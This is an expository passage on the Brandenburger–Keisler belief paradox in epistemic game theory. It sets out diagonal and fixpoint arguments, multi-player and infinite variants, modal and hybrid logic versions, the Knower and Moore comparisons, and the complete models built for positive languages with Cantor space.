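The Basic Lemma follows from these by reasoning that uses only "and", "there is" and "if … then", without "not" and without the principle that every statement is either true or false. Brandenburger and Keisler's proof splits into two cases, but the argument also works for intuitionist logicians, who reject that principle. Once q(x₀) is equivalent to its own negation, supposing q(x₀) leads to a contradiction, which proves "not q(x₀)". The equivalence then gives q(x₀), and intuitionists accept both steps. Negation is harder to do without, because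 the theorem can fail for languages that lack it.

The fixpoint lemma is a two-person form of a result that F. William Lawvere published in 1969. In the case of sets, let V be a set of values, and let g assign to each element x of a set X a function g(x) from X to V. Lawvere's lemma states that if every function from X to V is g(c) for some c, then every function α from V to V has a fixed point, a value v with α(v) = v. To prove it, let p(x) = α(g(x)(x)). By hypothesis, p is g(c) for some c, so p(c) = g(c)(c). The definition of p then gives p(c) = α(g(c)(c)) = α(p(c)), so p(c) is a fixed point of α.

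If V contains only "true" and "false", then g amounts to a relation on X, with g(c)(x) true when c bears the relation to x. Negation has no fixed point in V, so no relation can match every subset of X in this way, which is Cantor's theorem. Taking membership as the relation gives Russell's paradox. To connect this with Ann and Bob, Abramsky and Zvesper observe that Lawvere's proof compares p with g(c) only at c. The proof therefore works for a relation R if, for every p, some c satisfies "c bears R to c if and only if p(c)". The Basic Lemma shows that this condition holds for the relation "reaches", so the two-person lemma follows from the one-person lemma.

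Lawvere used his lemma to derive Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, and a later survey by Noson Yanofsky added the halting problem and many other results. Abramsky and Zvesper classify all of these as one-person results and say that the extension to two persons had remained an open question.

### Why Ann believes and Bob assumes

The paradoxical sentence has an unusual pattern, in which one player *believes* that the other *assumes* something. The composite relation explains it.

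Russell's argument shows that no relation on a single set can be complete, meaning that for every definable non-empty set p, some element bears the relation to exactly the members of p. Suppose that for every definable non-empty set p of Ann's states, Bob has a state that assumes p. Then the set of Bob's states that assume p is non-empty and definable. If Ann has a state that believes this set, that state reaches exactly the members of p. So "reaches" is complete if Bob can assume every definable non-empty set of Ann's states and Ann can believe every definable non-empty set of Bob's states. Abramsky and Zvesper call this the Composition Lemma and describe it as completeness passing back along a chain of beliefs, here from Bob's relation to a relation that starts with Ann.

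Ann only has to believe, because Bob considers the same states of hers possible in every state where he assumes p. It makes no difference which of those states of Bob's she considers possible, or how many. Bob has to assume, because his relation determines where the chain ends. If he merely believed p, he might consider only some of its members possible, and then Ann might reach only some of them too.

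Abramsky and Zvesper also prove a converse, which shows that belief is the weakest condition one can place on the first player. Suppose Ann never believes some definable set Y of Bob's states. We can then add a third player with two states, 0 and 1, and let Bob's states in Y see only 1 and his other states see only 0. Every state in Y assumes {1}, so Bob's new relation is complete if {1} is the only set he is required to assume. To reach exactly {1}, Ann would have to see only states in Y, which means believing Y, and she never does. So Bob's completeness does not pass back to her.

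The construction depends on choosing the third player's states, Bob's relation to them and the sets that count as definable. Abramsky and Zvesper acknowledge assuming a free choice of those sets and would like a more general version. An analyst who has already fixed a language for Ann and Bob cannot choose the sets freely. The converse therefore explains why the pattern is the right one in general, but leaves open whether less would be enough in a particular model.

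### Three players and more

The chain can pass through any number of players, as long as it returns to the one with whom it began. Suppose that Ann has beliefs about Bob, Bob has beliefs about Carol, and Carol has beliefs about Ann. Write x, y and z for their states. A state x of Ann now reaches x′ if x sees some y that sees some z that sees x′. In symbols, the three-player diagonal formula is

D₃(x): ∀y∀z[(Pᵃ(x, y) ∧ Pᵇ(y, z)) → ¬Pᶜ(z, x)].

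It is the formal counterpart of "Ann believes that Bob believes that Carol's assumption is wrong". The impossible belief is

> Ann believes that Bob believes that Carol assumes that Ann believes that Bob believes that Carol's assumption is wrong.

Suppose Ann had this belief in some state x₀. Then every state of Bob that x₀ sees would see only states of Carol that assume D₃. There is at least one such state of Carol, because x₀ sees some y and y sees some z. Each of these states sees exactly the members of D₃, so x₀ reaches exactly D₃. But D₃ is Russell's set for the new relation, and no state can reach exactly that set.

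A small model shows where the difficulty arises. Ann's states x₁ and x₂ both see only y₁. Bob's state y₁ sees only z₁, and his state y₂ sees only z₂. Carol's state z₁ sees only x₁, and her state z₂ sees only x₂. Both of Ann's states therefore reach only x₁, so x₂ is the only one that does not reach itself, and D₃ = {x₂}. Carol assumes D₃ in state z₂, and Bob believes that she does in state y₂. Ann has no state that believes Bob is in y₂, so we add x₃, which sees only y₂. Since x₃ reaches only x₂, not itself, it joins D₃. Carol's state z₂ sees x₂ but not x₃, so it no longer assumes D₃. If we let z₂ see x₃ as well, x₃ reaches itself and drops out of D₃, so z₂ still does not assume D₃, because it now sees a state outside it.

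The argument works the same way for longer chains of players. With a single player, there is no "believes", and the result is Russell's argument applied to the player's relation on their own states. Abramsky and Zvesper require only that Ann considers some state of Bob possible, that she believes Bob considers some state of Carol possible, and so on up to the last player. They do not require that a player considers some state possible at every state in the model.

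Russell's argument applies only if the chain of beliefs returns to Ann. If Carol had beliefs about a fourth player, Dave, instead of about Ann, the composite relation would lead from Ann's states to Dave's. It would have no diagonal, since no state of Ann is a state of Dave, and Russell's argument would not rule out its being complete. In most games, however, each player has beliefs about all the others, so any two players form a cycle. A three-player model of this kind contains a belief model for Ann and Bob, and the original theorem already shows that it is incomplete, provided neither relation between the two is total. The argument for the longer cycle identifies further beliefs that no such model can contain. It is a separate impossibility result only when each player has beliefs about the next player in the cycle and no one else.

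With infinitely many players, a paradox can arise even without this kind of circle. Başkent (2018), in *A Yabloesque paradox*, constructs one modelled on Yablo's paradox, an infinite list of sentences in which each states that all later ones are false and none refers to itself.

### What the game contributes

The reduction so far covers only the belief that Ann cannot hold. The theorem also requires D to be true somewhere. The composite relation gives another way to show this, without leaving the one-person setting.

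Suppose that "reaches" is complete, so that for each definable non-empty set of Ann's states, some state reaches exactly that set. Suppose also that D is empty, so that every state reaches itself. Let A be the set of Ann's states that reach all of her states. A is non-empty because some state reaches exactly Uᵃ, so some state w reaches exactly A. Since w reaches itself, w is in A and therefore reaches all of Ann's states. But w reaches only members of A, so A contains all of Ann's states, and each of them reaches all of her states. Then no state reaches exactly a smaller set, so if the language can define a smaller non-empty set, "reaches" is not complete.

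If Bob can assume and Ann can believe whatever the language defines, then "Ann believes that Bob rules out nothing" defines a set containing some but not all of Ann's states. Bob has a state in which he rules out nothing, and Ann has a state in which she believes he is in such a state, so the statement is true there. Because Bob's relation is not total, he also has a state in which he rules something out. Ann therefore has another state in which she believes that he rules something out, and the statement is false there.

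The whole theorem, and not only the verbal paradox, therefore reduces to an argument about one relation on one set. The argument also proves slightly more than the theorem states. It shows that no belief model can have Bob assume every definable non-empty set of Ann's states and Ann believe, though not necessarily assume, every definable non-empty set of his. By symmetry, the same holds with the players exchanged.

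Russell's paradox concerns one relation on one set, so it does not explain why the two-player version requires completeness of both players. Russell's relation cannot be complete however large the set is, because each element we add also adds sets that some element must match. With two players, either relation can be complete by itself. In Brandenburger and Keisler's example, Ann has three states and Bob has one state for each non-empty set of them. Giving Bob more states would leave the sets he has to cover unchanged and add to the sets Ann has to cover, which matters only if her relation must be complete too.

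Brandenburger and Keisler conclude that the problem intrinsically involves more than one player. Logic alone would allow an analyst to stop at a model in which Bob can assume everything about Ann and she can assume very little about him. Game theorists have a reason to go further, because they describe both players with the same tools and usually have no grounds for giving one a richer set of possible beliefs than the other.

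## Other diagnoses: Moore's paradox, the Knower and non-classical logic

Brandenburger and Keisler attribute the problem to having two players, each of whom must be able to form every belief about the other. Other logicians have asked whether it comes instead from what Ann believes about her own beliefs, from the phrase "Bob's assumption", or from classical logic. Most of them work in modal logic, and Brandenburger and Keisler also translated their theorem into it.

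### The theorem in modal logic

In modal logic, a formula is true at some *worlds* and false at others. Brandenburger and Keisler put the states of both players into one set of worlds with a single relation of seeing. The formula Uᵃ is true at Ann's states and Uᵇ at Bob's. Two operators describe what Ann thinks about Bob:

- □ᵃᵇφ ("Ann believes φ") is true at w if w is a state of Ann and φ is true at every state of Bob that w sees;
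- ♥ᵃᵇφ ("Ann assumes φ") is true at w if w is a state of Ann and the states of Bob that w sees are exactly the worlds where φ is true.

The operators □ᵇᵃ and ♥ᵇᵃ do the same for Bob. A model may also contain Ann's beliefs about herself, written □ᵃᵃ. Positive introspection is then □ᵃᵇφ → □ᵃᵃ□ᵃᵇφ, meaning that if Ann believes φ about Bob, she believes that she believes it. The theorem's proof never uses □ᵃᵃ, so it needs no introspection.

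The axioms for the assumption operator are short if the language also has an operator meaning "in every world". Brandenburger and Keisler adapt them from a 2005 paper by Bonanno on belief revision. One axiom expresses the idea of a strongest belief: if a player assumes φ and believes ψ, then ψ is true in every world where φ is true. Another is that a player believes whatever he or she assumes.

Ordinary modal formulas cannot express the diagonal statement, so Brandenburger and Keisler add a symbol D and stipulate where it is true. The formal version of the paradox is that ¬□ᵃᵇ♥ᵇᵃ(Uᵃ ∧ D) is true at every world. Uᵃ restricts D to Ann's states, because D can also be true at Bob's states and Bob's assumptions here concern only Ann's.

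The printed definition of D needs a small correction, because it counts all the states that a state sees, including those of the same player. Suppose that Ann's state x₀ sees itself and Bob's state y₀, while her state x₁ sees only y₁. Let y₀ see only x₁, and y₁ only x₀. D is false at x₀, because x₀ sees a state that sees it back, namely itself. Among Ann's states, D is therefore true only at x₁. Bob then assumes Uᵃ ∧ D at y₀, and Ann at x₀ believes that he does, which should be impossible. If D counts only the opponent's states, as in the original diagonal formula, it is true at x₀ as well. Bob then no longer assumes Uᵃ ∧ D at y₀, and the result holds.

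Theorem 7.5 restates the list of seven places where a belief may be missing. Corollary 7.6 gives a second list, without the belief operators.

| Theorem 7.5 | Corollary 7.6 |
|---|---|
| Uᵃ | Uᵃ |
| Uᵇ | Uᵇ |
| ♥ᵇᵃUᵃ | ♥ᵇᵃUᵃ |
| □ᵃᵇ♥ᵇᵃUᵃ | ♥ᵃᵇ♥ᵇᵃUᵃ |
| □ᵇᵃ□ᵃᵇ♥ᵇᵃUᵃ | ♥ᵇᵃ♥ᵃᵇ♥ᵇᵃUᵃ |
| Uᵃ ∧ D | Uᵃ ∧ D |
| ♥ᵇᵃ(Uᵃ ∧ D) | ♥ᵇᵃ(Uᵃ ∧ D) |

The corollary follows because assuming implies believing. In a state where Ann assumes that Bob assumes that she assumes that he rules out nothing, she also believes that he believes that she believes it, so the earlier proof still works. So even a language in which the players can talk only about assumptions has no complete model.

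Brandenburger and Keisler leave open the reverse case, whether the players could assume every statement that contains "believes" but not "assumes". Their argument does not settle this because it needs the assumption operator ♥ even to express "Bob rules out nothing". The nearest formula with the belief operator, □ᵇᵃUᵃ, is true at all of Bob's states.

### A name for the present state

Pacuit's *Understanding the Brandenburger-Keisler paradox* (2007) studies the paradox in two other frameworks. The first consists of *neighbourhood models*, in which each state comes with a list of the sets that the player believes there. In a belief model, that list contains only the set of states that the player's state sees and every set that includes it. A neighbourhood model allows other lists, so Bob might believe two sets without believing their overlap. If his list then has no set contained in all the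 others, he has no strongest belief for Ann to be right or wrong about.

Pacuit's second framework is *hybrid logic*, which adds names for individual worlds to modal logic. A name is a formula that is true at exactly one world. In the stronger hybrid languages, an operator ↓s gives the name s to whichever world we are evaluating the formula at. With it we can write the diagonal statement out in full:

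↓s □ᵃᵇ□ᵇᵃ¬s.

In words, the formula is "call Ann's present state s; Ann believes that Bob believes that she is not in s", and it defines D. The name s makes it possible to compare a state with itself, which ordinary modal logic cannot do.

Pacuit shows that the paradox is a theorem of a suitable hybrid logic. The language of this logic can define D, so the analyst no longer has to stipulate what the symbol means. His result identifies what a language needs to express the missing belief, though it does not extend the impossibility to new models. An analyst who wants to keep that belief out of the players' language has to keep them from comparing a state with itself in this way.

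The name s also stands for Ann's actual state even inside "Ann believes", whether or not she knows she is in that state. Philosophers call such a belief *de re*, meaning that it is about a particular thing however the believer thinks of it. The phrase "Bob's assumption" raises the same issue.

### "Bob's assumption" as a description

Holliday and Pacuit treat "Bob's assumption" as a definite description, a phrase that picks out whatever fits it. Beliefs about such a thing have two readings. Suppose that Bob's strangest belief is that the universe has 63 spatial dimensions. If Ann thinks the universe doesn't have 63 dimensions, she believes *de re* that Bob's strangest belief is false, even if she has no idea that he holds it. She can also believe this *de dicto*, under the description "Bob's strangest belief", for example because someone she trusts tells her that it is false without saying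 what it is. In that case, she may herself think that the universe has 63 dimensions.

Let F be the statement "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is false". Bob can assume F without difficulty. In Holliday and Pacuit's example, Ann is a contrarian who rejects whatever Bob believes, apart from logical truths, and Bob's strongest belief about her is that she is such a contrarian. A contradiction arises when Ann believes that Bob assumes F.

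Holliday and Pacuit derive a contradiction by supposing that Ann's beliefs are consistent and closed under logic, that she is right about her own beliefs, and that she is aware of which beliefs she has and lacks. On the *de dicto* reading, the derivation follows the earlier verbal argument. Because Ann believes that Bob's assumption is F, F is true if and only if she believes that F is false. F cannot be true, because she is right about her own beliefs, and it cannot be false, because she is aware of the beliefs she lacks.

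The *de re* reading is harder because Ann may be mistaken about what Bob actually assumes, and the equivalence then fails. Holliday and Pacuit's axioms for this reading seem too strong. They imply that Ann is aware of her *de re* beliefs as such, but in the example she believes of Bob's actual assumption that it is false without realising that it is his. Their second proof, which uses models, avoids this problem. Bob assumes F in every state that Ann considers possible. Because she is introspective, she has the same beliefs in all those states, so F is true in all of them or in none. Both cases lead to a contradiction. If F is true in all of them, she believes that it is true and not that it is false, which makes it false there. If F is true in none, she believes that it is false, which makes it true there.

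Neither derivation relies on Bob's own beliefs. Holliday and Pacuit conclude that the description is the central issue, and that the result is the same whether it picks out a proposition that Ann believes or one that Bob believes. Their version also answers the objection that people may have no strongest belief, since the argument works equally well with other descriptions.

This is convincing about the sentence, but the theorem is about which assumptions a model can contain. In Holliday and Pacuit's models, a description picks out at most one proposition at each world. Nothing requires that Bob can assume, or Ann can believe, every statement in the language. The models therefore have no holes in Brandenburger and Keisler's sense. They have no state at which the sentence is true, just as they have none at which Ann both believes and does not believe that it is raining.

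### The Knower

Holliday and Pacuit's analysis connects Ann and Bob with the Knower paradox, which David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960. The Knower concerns one person and a sentence S that is equivalent to "Ann knows that S is false". In a language that contains enough arithmetic, and in which "knows" applies to sentences, Kurt Gödel's method of numbering sentences produces such an S, and the equivalence is provable. (Löb's theorem relies on a sentence of the same kind.)

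The argument makes three assumptions about knowledge. What Ann knows is true; she knows that this is so in the case of S; and she knows whatever follows by logic and arithmetic from what she knows. It then runs as follows:

1. Suppose S is true. By the equivalence, Ann knows that S is false.
2. What Ann knows is true, so S is false. This contradicts the supposition, so S is false.
3. Besides logic and arithmetic, steps 1 and 2 used only one premise: if Ann knows that S is false, then S is false. By the second assumption she knows this premise, so by the third she knows that S is false.
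4. By the equivalence, S is true, which contradicts step 2.

Beliefs can be false, so this argument does not work unchanged for belief. Richmond Thomason published a version for belief in 1980, and Holliday and Pacuit derive one in their own logic by the same route as the paradox of Ann and Bob.

| | The Knower | Ann and Bob, according to Holliday and Pacuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | S: Ann knows that S is false | F: Ann believes that Bob's assumption is false |
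| Source of the circularity | A provable equivalence in arithmetic | Ann's belief that Bob assumes F |
| Why the statement cannot be true | What Ann knows is true | Ann is right about her own beliefs |
| Why it cannot be false | Ann knows what she can derive from what she knows | Ann is aware of the beliefs she lacks |

The last row differs because the equivalence in the Knower is a theorem, so Ann can be expected to know it and its consequences. But the claim that Bob assumes F is only a supposition about one situation. Holliday and Pacuit point out that reasoning from such a supposition cannot use the rule that Ann believes all theorems. The argument uses negative introspection instead.

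One familiar response to the Knower treats "Ann knows that" as an operator, like □, instead of a predicate that applies to names of sentences. The equivalence for S is then no longer provable, so the argument cannot begin. Holliday and Pacuit show, however, that descriptions of propositions can bring the circularity back. The response also does not help with Brandenburger and Keisler's theorem, since belief and assumption are already operators in its modal version.

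### Whether the paradox is Moore's

G. E. Moore's sentence "It is raining but I don't believe it" can be true, yet the speaker cannot sensibly believe it. Similarly, "Bob assumes D" can be true although Ann can never believe it. Yamada asks whether the two cases have the same explanation.

Suppose Ann believes Moore's sentence, "It is raining and I do not believe that it is raining." The two parts of her belief conflict only if she has positive introspection, meaning that whenever she believes something, she also believes that she believes it. Without positive introspection, her beliefs are peculiar but consistent. Yamada gives a model with two states, where it rains only in the second and in each state Ann is sure that she is in the other. In the second state, she does not believe that it is raining, because she is sure that she is in the first. In the first state, she is sure that she is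 in the second, so she believes Moore's sentence, though wrongly, since it is dry.

Yamada proves a general result for one player whose beliefs need only be consistent. If a statement is built from "believes", "and" and "not", and is true in some state of some model, then the player can believe it. The proof takes a state w where the statement is true and adds a new state that sees only w, so the player believes the statement in the new state. The statement remains true at w because neither w nor any state reachable from it sees the new state.

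The same construction fails for "Bob assumes D". In the model patched hole by hole, adding x₄ enlarged D, so Bob no longer assumed it at y₄. Whether a player believes something depends only on the states that player sees, but whether Bob assumes D also depends on the states of Ann he does not see, so adding a state can make him stop assuming it.

The impossibility for Ann and Bob therefore requires only that Ann's beliefs be consistent, whereas the impossibility of believing Moore's sentence also requires introspection. Yamada still classifies the paradox as Moorean in a generalized sense, in which a statement φ is Moorean for Ann if it is equivalent to "φ, but Ann does not believe φ". "Bob assumes D" qualifies because Ann never believes it, so the second clause adds nothing. For the same reason, any statement that Ann could never believe qualifies, whatever the cause. The label describes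 what the two cases share but doesn't explain it. Yamada attributes the case of Ann and Bob to a diagonal argument like Russell's.

The comparison also gives a reason to resist Holliday and Pacuit's view that the second player is incidental. Yamada notes that in the one-player version of the formal paradox, no state can assume the diagonal statement, so there is no truth for the player to miss. With two players, Bob can assume D, so there is a fact about one player that the other cannot believe.

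### Giving up classical logic or ordinary sets

One can also respond to a contradiction by changing the logic. Holliday and Pacuit discuss Michael Caie, who responded to a related paradox about belief by denying that an agent always either believes a proposition or does not. They leave open whether this would work for Ann and Bob. Dropping that principle is not enough for the formal version. Intuitionists also reject it and can still prove that Ann never believes that Bob assumes D, so the logic would have to be weaker than intuitionistic logic.

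Başkent (2015), in *Some non-classical approaches to the Brandenburger–Keisler paradox*, offers two kinds of model in which he says the paradox is solved. One kind uses *non-well-founded* sets. Standard set theory forbids a set from being a member of itself or of one of its own members. This is a problem if we want each state to be the set of states it sees. If x and y see only each other, then x = {y} and y = {x}, so x would be a member of its own member. Non-well-founded set theory permits such circular membership.

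This theory drops the ban on circular membership, but Brandenburger and Keisler's proof never uses that ban. They treat seeing as a relation between states and make no assumption about what the states are. So a non-well-founded model has a hole like any other if every state sees something, neither relation is total and the logic is classical. It could contain the impossible belief only if it also violated one of these conditions or if D meant something different. Karimi (2018), in *A Non-Self-Referential Paradox in Epistemic Game Theory*, describes Başkent as having shown that the paradox persists in both of his frameworks, though with different properties.

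Başkent's other kind of model uses *paraconsistent* logic, in which a statement can be both true and false without every other statement following from it. Here "solved" and "persists" may be compatible, because the paradoxical sentence can have a model even though a contradiction still follows from it. This might work as it does in the topological models of modal logic that Başkent draws on. In one such scheme, each statement is true on a region that includes its boundary. Its negation is true outside the region and also on the boundary, so both are true on the boundary. If Ann's state x₀ lies on the boundary of D, then "x₀ is in D if and only if it is not" no longer rules x₀ out.

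D could be both true and false at x₀ in two ways, and each has a drawback. In the first, Ann sees a state of Bob that both sees x₀ and does not see it. Bob then considers her state possible and also rules it out, so there is no longer a definite set of states that he assumes. In the second, a state still either sees another or does not, and only the meaning of "not" in D has changed. D can then be true at x₀ even though Ann sees a state that sees x₀, so D no longer means that Ann is sure Bob has ruled out her actual state. Either way, the theorem still holds for the models it is about.

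Classical logic can already describe people who hold contradictory beliefs, so the existence of such people does not by itself justify the paraconsistent approach. A player whose state has no accessible states believes everything, including that Bob assumes D. Brandenburger and Keisler exclude such states by definition. A paraconsistent model goes further by allowing contradictory facts about what a player believes. Even then, it makes only the last belief on the theorem's list possible, and a complete model would also have to contain every other belief that the language can describe.

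### Infinitely many players, or infinitely many times

In Stephen Yablo's infinite list, each sentence is equivalent to "all the later sentences are false". If one of them is true, the next one is false, and so are all the sentences after that. But if all the sentences after the next one are false, the next one is true, which is a contradiction. So no sentence on the list can be true. But then all the sentences after the first are false, which makes the first one true.

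Başkent's version replaces the list with an endless queue of players who have beliefs only about those behind them. Let Aₙ be the statement that player n believes that every player k behind n assumes Aₗ to be false for each player l behind k. Başkent argues that no classical model makes these statements true, and gives a paraconsistent model that does. However, if "assumes" is defined as in belief models, a classical model also makes them true. In this model, each player k has three states, which see the following states of every later player l.

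| State of player k | States of player l that it sees | Aₖ |
|---|---|---|
| aₖ | bₗ | true |
| bₖ | bₗ, cₗ | false |
| cₖ | cₗ | false |

A player assumes that every later statement is false when the states the player sees are exactly the states b and c of everyone behind. This happens only at the states bₖ. Aₖ is true at a state that sees only b-states, so it is true only at aₖ, as in the table. Every Aₙ is therefore true somewhere. Başkent's argument for a contradiction takes what must hold in the states that player n considers possible and applies it to states that n rules out. So the queue is not an exception to the rule that a diagonal argument needs a chain of beliefs that returns to its starting point.

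Karimi's version does lead to a contradiction. He begins with infinitely many pairs of players, then replaces them with a single Ann and Bob at successive times. The set of states stays the same, but what a player considers possible in a given state may change. It is impossible that, from some time on, Ann always believes that Bob assumes that at all later times she will believe his assumption is wrong. Karimi's printed proof covers only a state in which Ann rules out nothing, but reasoning like Yablo's covers the rest.

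Suppose Ann has this belief in state x₀ at every time from k on, and let Dₙ be the diagonal set at time n. At each time n ≥ k, if x₀ sees a state of Bob, that state sees exactly the states of Ann that belong to Dₘ for every m > n.

- Suppose that x₀ belongs to all the diagonal sets after some time n, where n is k or later. Then it also belongs to all those after n + 1. So at time n + 1, the states that x₀ sees all see it back, and x₀ is not in Dₙ₊₁, which contradicts the supposition.
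- Suppose that there is no such time. Then from k on, no state that x₀ sees ever sees it back, so x₀ belongs to every diagonal set from k on. In particular it belongs to all those after k, which again contradicts the supposition.

None of Karimi's statements refers to its own time, but the chain of beliefs is still circular because at every time Bob's beliefs are about the same set of Ann's states, which includes x₀.

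## Complete models that exist, and what each gives up

The impossibility theorem rules out any model in which each player can assume, and not just believe, every statement that is true somewhere, and in which the players' language can describe who sees whom and express negation. Brandenburger and Keisler drop these requirements one at a time, and each time they find a model that meets the others.

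### Asking less of the players

Suppose first that the players only have to believe things. Brandenburger and Keisler call a model *weakly complete* if, for every non-empty set of one player's states, definable or not, the other player has a state that believes it. Such a model exists for any choice of strategies (Proposition 9.2). Give the players infinite sets of types of the same size, at least as large as either set of strategies. Bob then has as many states as Ann has types, so we can pair them one to one and let each of Ann's types see only the state paired with it. Do the same for Bob. Any non-empty set Y of Bob's states contains some state y, and Ann's type that sees only y believes Y.

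In this model each player is certain of a single state of the other, including the other's strategy and every belief. No type of Ann is sure only that Bob shows heads. Every set with two or more members is a hole. A weakly complete model may also contain less opinionated types, but it must include the fully opinionated ones, because a player can believe {y} only if she considers y the only possible state.

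Alternatively, we can keep "assumes" and require completeness for only one player. A model is *semi-complete* for Ann if she can assume every non-empty set of Bob's states. Whatever Bob's types see, we can build such a model by fixing his strategies and types and giving Ann one type for each non-empty set of his states (Proposition 9.4).

In Matching Pennies with two types for Bob, he has four states and Ann needs fifteen types, which with her two strategies gives her thirty states. For Bob's set of types to be complete too, he would need 2³⁰ − 1 types, more than a billion, and Ann's fifteen types would then cover almost none of the subsets of his enlarged set of states.

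### Leaving beliefs out of the language

The third option keeps both players and "assumes", but uses a language that cannot describe beliefs. The construction with infinitely many states (Example 4.4) works this way. For Matching Pennies, a small model is enough. Ann has three types: one assumes that Bob shows heads, one assumes that he shows tails, and one rules nothing out. Bob has three types of the same kind. If the language mentions only strategies, it defines three non-empty sets of each player's states, and the model is complete.

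But Bob has no type that believes "Ann is sure that Bob shows heads", because each of his types considers all three of Ann's types possible. The model therefore has a large gap, beginning with the first statement about beliefs, and an analyst needs such statements to say that Bob believes Ann is rational.

### Giving up "not"

Brandenburger and Keisler's main positive result is for a language that can describe beliefs but has no negation. A *positive* statement starts from basic facts, such as which state sees which and who plays what, and combines them with "and", "or", "for every", "there is", "believes" and "assumes". "Believes" and "assumes" need their own rules because their definitions use "if p then q", which is equivalent to "not p, or q" and so contains a negation. For any finite or countable sets of strategies, there is a countable model that is complete for its positive language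 (Theorem 10.2).

The proof first builds a larger model, in which the types are infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. The set of all these sequences is called *Cantor space*. Two sequences are close if they agree for a long stretch at the start. In the spaces used here, a set is *compact* if it contains every point that its members come arbitrarily close to. For example, the sequences 1000…, 0100…, 0010… and so on approach 0000…, so a set that contains all of them but not 0000… is not compact. The set whose only member is 0000… is compact, but its complement is not.

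The model takes four steps to build (Theorem 10.4):

1. Let the types of each player be the points of Cantor space. If there are finitely many strategies, two states are close when they have the same strategy and their types are close.
2. Collect all the non-empty compact sets of Bob's states. These sets form a space of their own, in which two sets are close if every member of each is close to some member of the other. This space is also compact.
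3. By a standard theorem of topology, there is a continuous map from Cantor space onto any compact space that has a notion of distance. So there is a continuous map that assigns a compact set of Bob's states to each type of Ann and leaves out no such set.
4. Let each type of Ann see exactly the members of the set assigned to it, and do the same for Bob.

Every non-empty compact set of one player's states is now the assumption of some type of the other player. Brandenburger and Keisler call such a model *topologically complete*. There are enough types for this because Cantor space has only as many compact subsets as points, although it has many more subsets altogether. Assigning assumptions to types also creates no new compact sets, because whether a set of sequences is compact does not depend on what the types assume.

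It remains to check that positive statements define compact sets. Suppose that Ann's states x₁, x₂, x₃, … approach a state x. Because the map is continuous, the sets they see approach the set that x sees. This gives the following facts:

- If each xₙ sees yₙ, and the states yₙ approach y, then x sees y. So the basic relation of seeing is compact.
- If each xₙ sees only members of a compact set Y, so does x. So "believes Y" defines a compact set.
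- If each xₙ sees exactly the members of Y, so does x. So "assumes Y" defines a compact set.

"And" takes the overlap of two compact sets and "or" takes their union, so both preserve compactness, as do the quantifiers. Only "not" can turn a compact set into a non-compact one. So whenever a positive statement is true at some state of one player, some state of the other assumes it. The Löwenheim–Skolem theorem then gives the countable model.

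### What happens to the diagonal formula

The impossibility theorem still applies to this model, so some first-order statement must be missing from the positive language. Proposition 10.3 shows that it is D. The negation of D is positive:

∃y[Pᵃ(x, y) ∧ Pᵇ(y, x)]

The players can therefore say that Ann sees a state of Bob that sees her back. If they could also define D by a positive statement, they could express every statement on the theorem's list, since the first five are positive and the last only adds "assumes" to D. A model complete for the positive language would then have no hole anywhere on the list, which is impossible.

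D is nevertheless true at some of Ann's states, by Lemma 5.5. In those states she is sure that Bob is wrong about her. In the topological model, Bob cannot assume that she is in one of them, because D is not compact. The closest he can come is to assume D̄, which is D together with its limit points.

D̄ is compact, so Bob has states that assume it, and Ann has a state x₀ in which she believes that he is in one of them. By Abramsky and Zvesper's Basic Lemma, x₀ is in D̄ exactly when it is not in D. If x₀ were outside D̄, it would therefore be in D, which is impossible because D̄ contains D. So x₀ is in D̄ but not in D. This means that in x₀ Ann sees a state of Bob that sees x₀, although there are states arbitrarily close to x₀ in which she is sure that he is wrong.

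Without "not", the players can still express many negative statements. If there are finitely many strategies, "Bob does not play s" means that he plays one of the others. "Ann does not believe φ" means that she sees some state of Bob at which φ is false. By moving each "not" inward in this way, we can turn any statement about strategies that uses "believes", "and", "or" and "not" into a positive one. The topological model is therefore complete for all such statements. The method fails for "does not see" and "does not assume", so it does not apply to D, which is a statement about not seeing.

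### Why positive languages avoid the contradiction

Abramsky and Zvesper explain the escape with their fixpoint lemma, which says that if the players can believe and assume enough, every operation on statements that the language can define has a fixed point. Negation has no fixed point, but "and", "or" and the quantifiers produce only *monotone* operations, meaning operations O for which O(S) implies O(S′) whenever S implies S′. Knaster and Tarski proved that every monotone operation has a fixed point, provided that we can form the disjunction of any collection of statements, even an infinite one.

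To prove it, let S be the disjunction of all statements T that imply O(T). Each such T implies S, so O(T) implies O(S), and therefore T implies O(S). Since this holds for every such T, S implies O(S). Applying O to both sides gives that O(S) implies O(O(S)). So O(S) is one of the statements T and therefore implies S, which makes S and O(S) equivalent.

Monotone operations already have the fixed points that the lemma requires, so no contradiction follows. This does not prove that a complete model exists, and proving that requires a construction like the one with compact sets.

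The explanation also leaves out "assumes", which is not monotone. If Ann assumes that Bob shows heads, she does not assume the weaker statement that he shows heads or tails. Brandenburger and Keisler's positive language can include the operator because a statement inside "assumes" may describe the opponent but may not refer to any particular state of the player. Without this restriction, D would return. Let φ be "Bob shows heads", and consider the following statement about Ann's state x:

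> Some state of Ann assumes φ and also assumes "φ, or x sees a state that sees x back".

If x sees such a state, the second assumption is true of Bob in all his states, so it differs from φ, and no state assumes both. If x sees no such state, the second assumption reduces to φ, which some state assumes if the model is complete. So the statement is true exactly when x is in D, although it contains no "not".

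### Belief statements without "assumes"

In Problem 7.7, Brandenburger and Keisler ask whether a model can be complete for all modal statements built from Uᵃ, Uᵇ and the symbol D without "assumes". The statements may contain "believes" and "not", and the players must still be able to assume them. The four-state model from which the patching began gives an easy positive answer to the problem as worded. In that model, x₁ sees both of Bob's states and x₂ sees only y₁, while y₁ sees both of Ann's states and y₂ sees only x₁.

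In this model, whenever one state sees another, the other sees it back, so D is false everywhere. Uᵃ, Uᵇ and D are each true at all of a player's states or at none of them, and the same holds for any statement built from them with "and", "not" and "believes". It holds for "believes" because a player who sees at least one state believes whatever is true at all the opponent's states and nothing that is false at all of them. (For beliefs about oneself, let each state consider only itself possible.) The only non-empty sets that the players have to assume are therefore Uᵃ and Uᵇ; y₁ assumes Uᵃ and x₁ assumes Uᵇ. This argument requires that a statement about Bob define only Bob's states. The printed definition of a hole omits that restriction, so "true or false" would be a hole in every model.

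D has to be false at every state of Ann's in any such model, which makes the answer less encouraging than it looks. Suppose D were true at one of Ann's states. Bob would need a state y₀ that assumes D. "Bob believes D" would then be true at y₀, so Ann would need a state x₀ that assumes "Bob believes D". Every state that x₀ sees would see only members of D, and one of them, y₀, would see all the members of D. So x₀ would reach exactly the members of D in two steps, which Russell's argument rules out.

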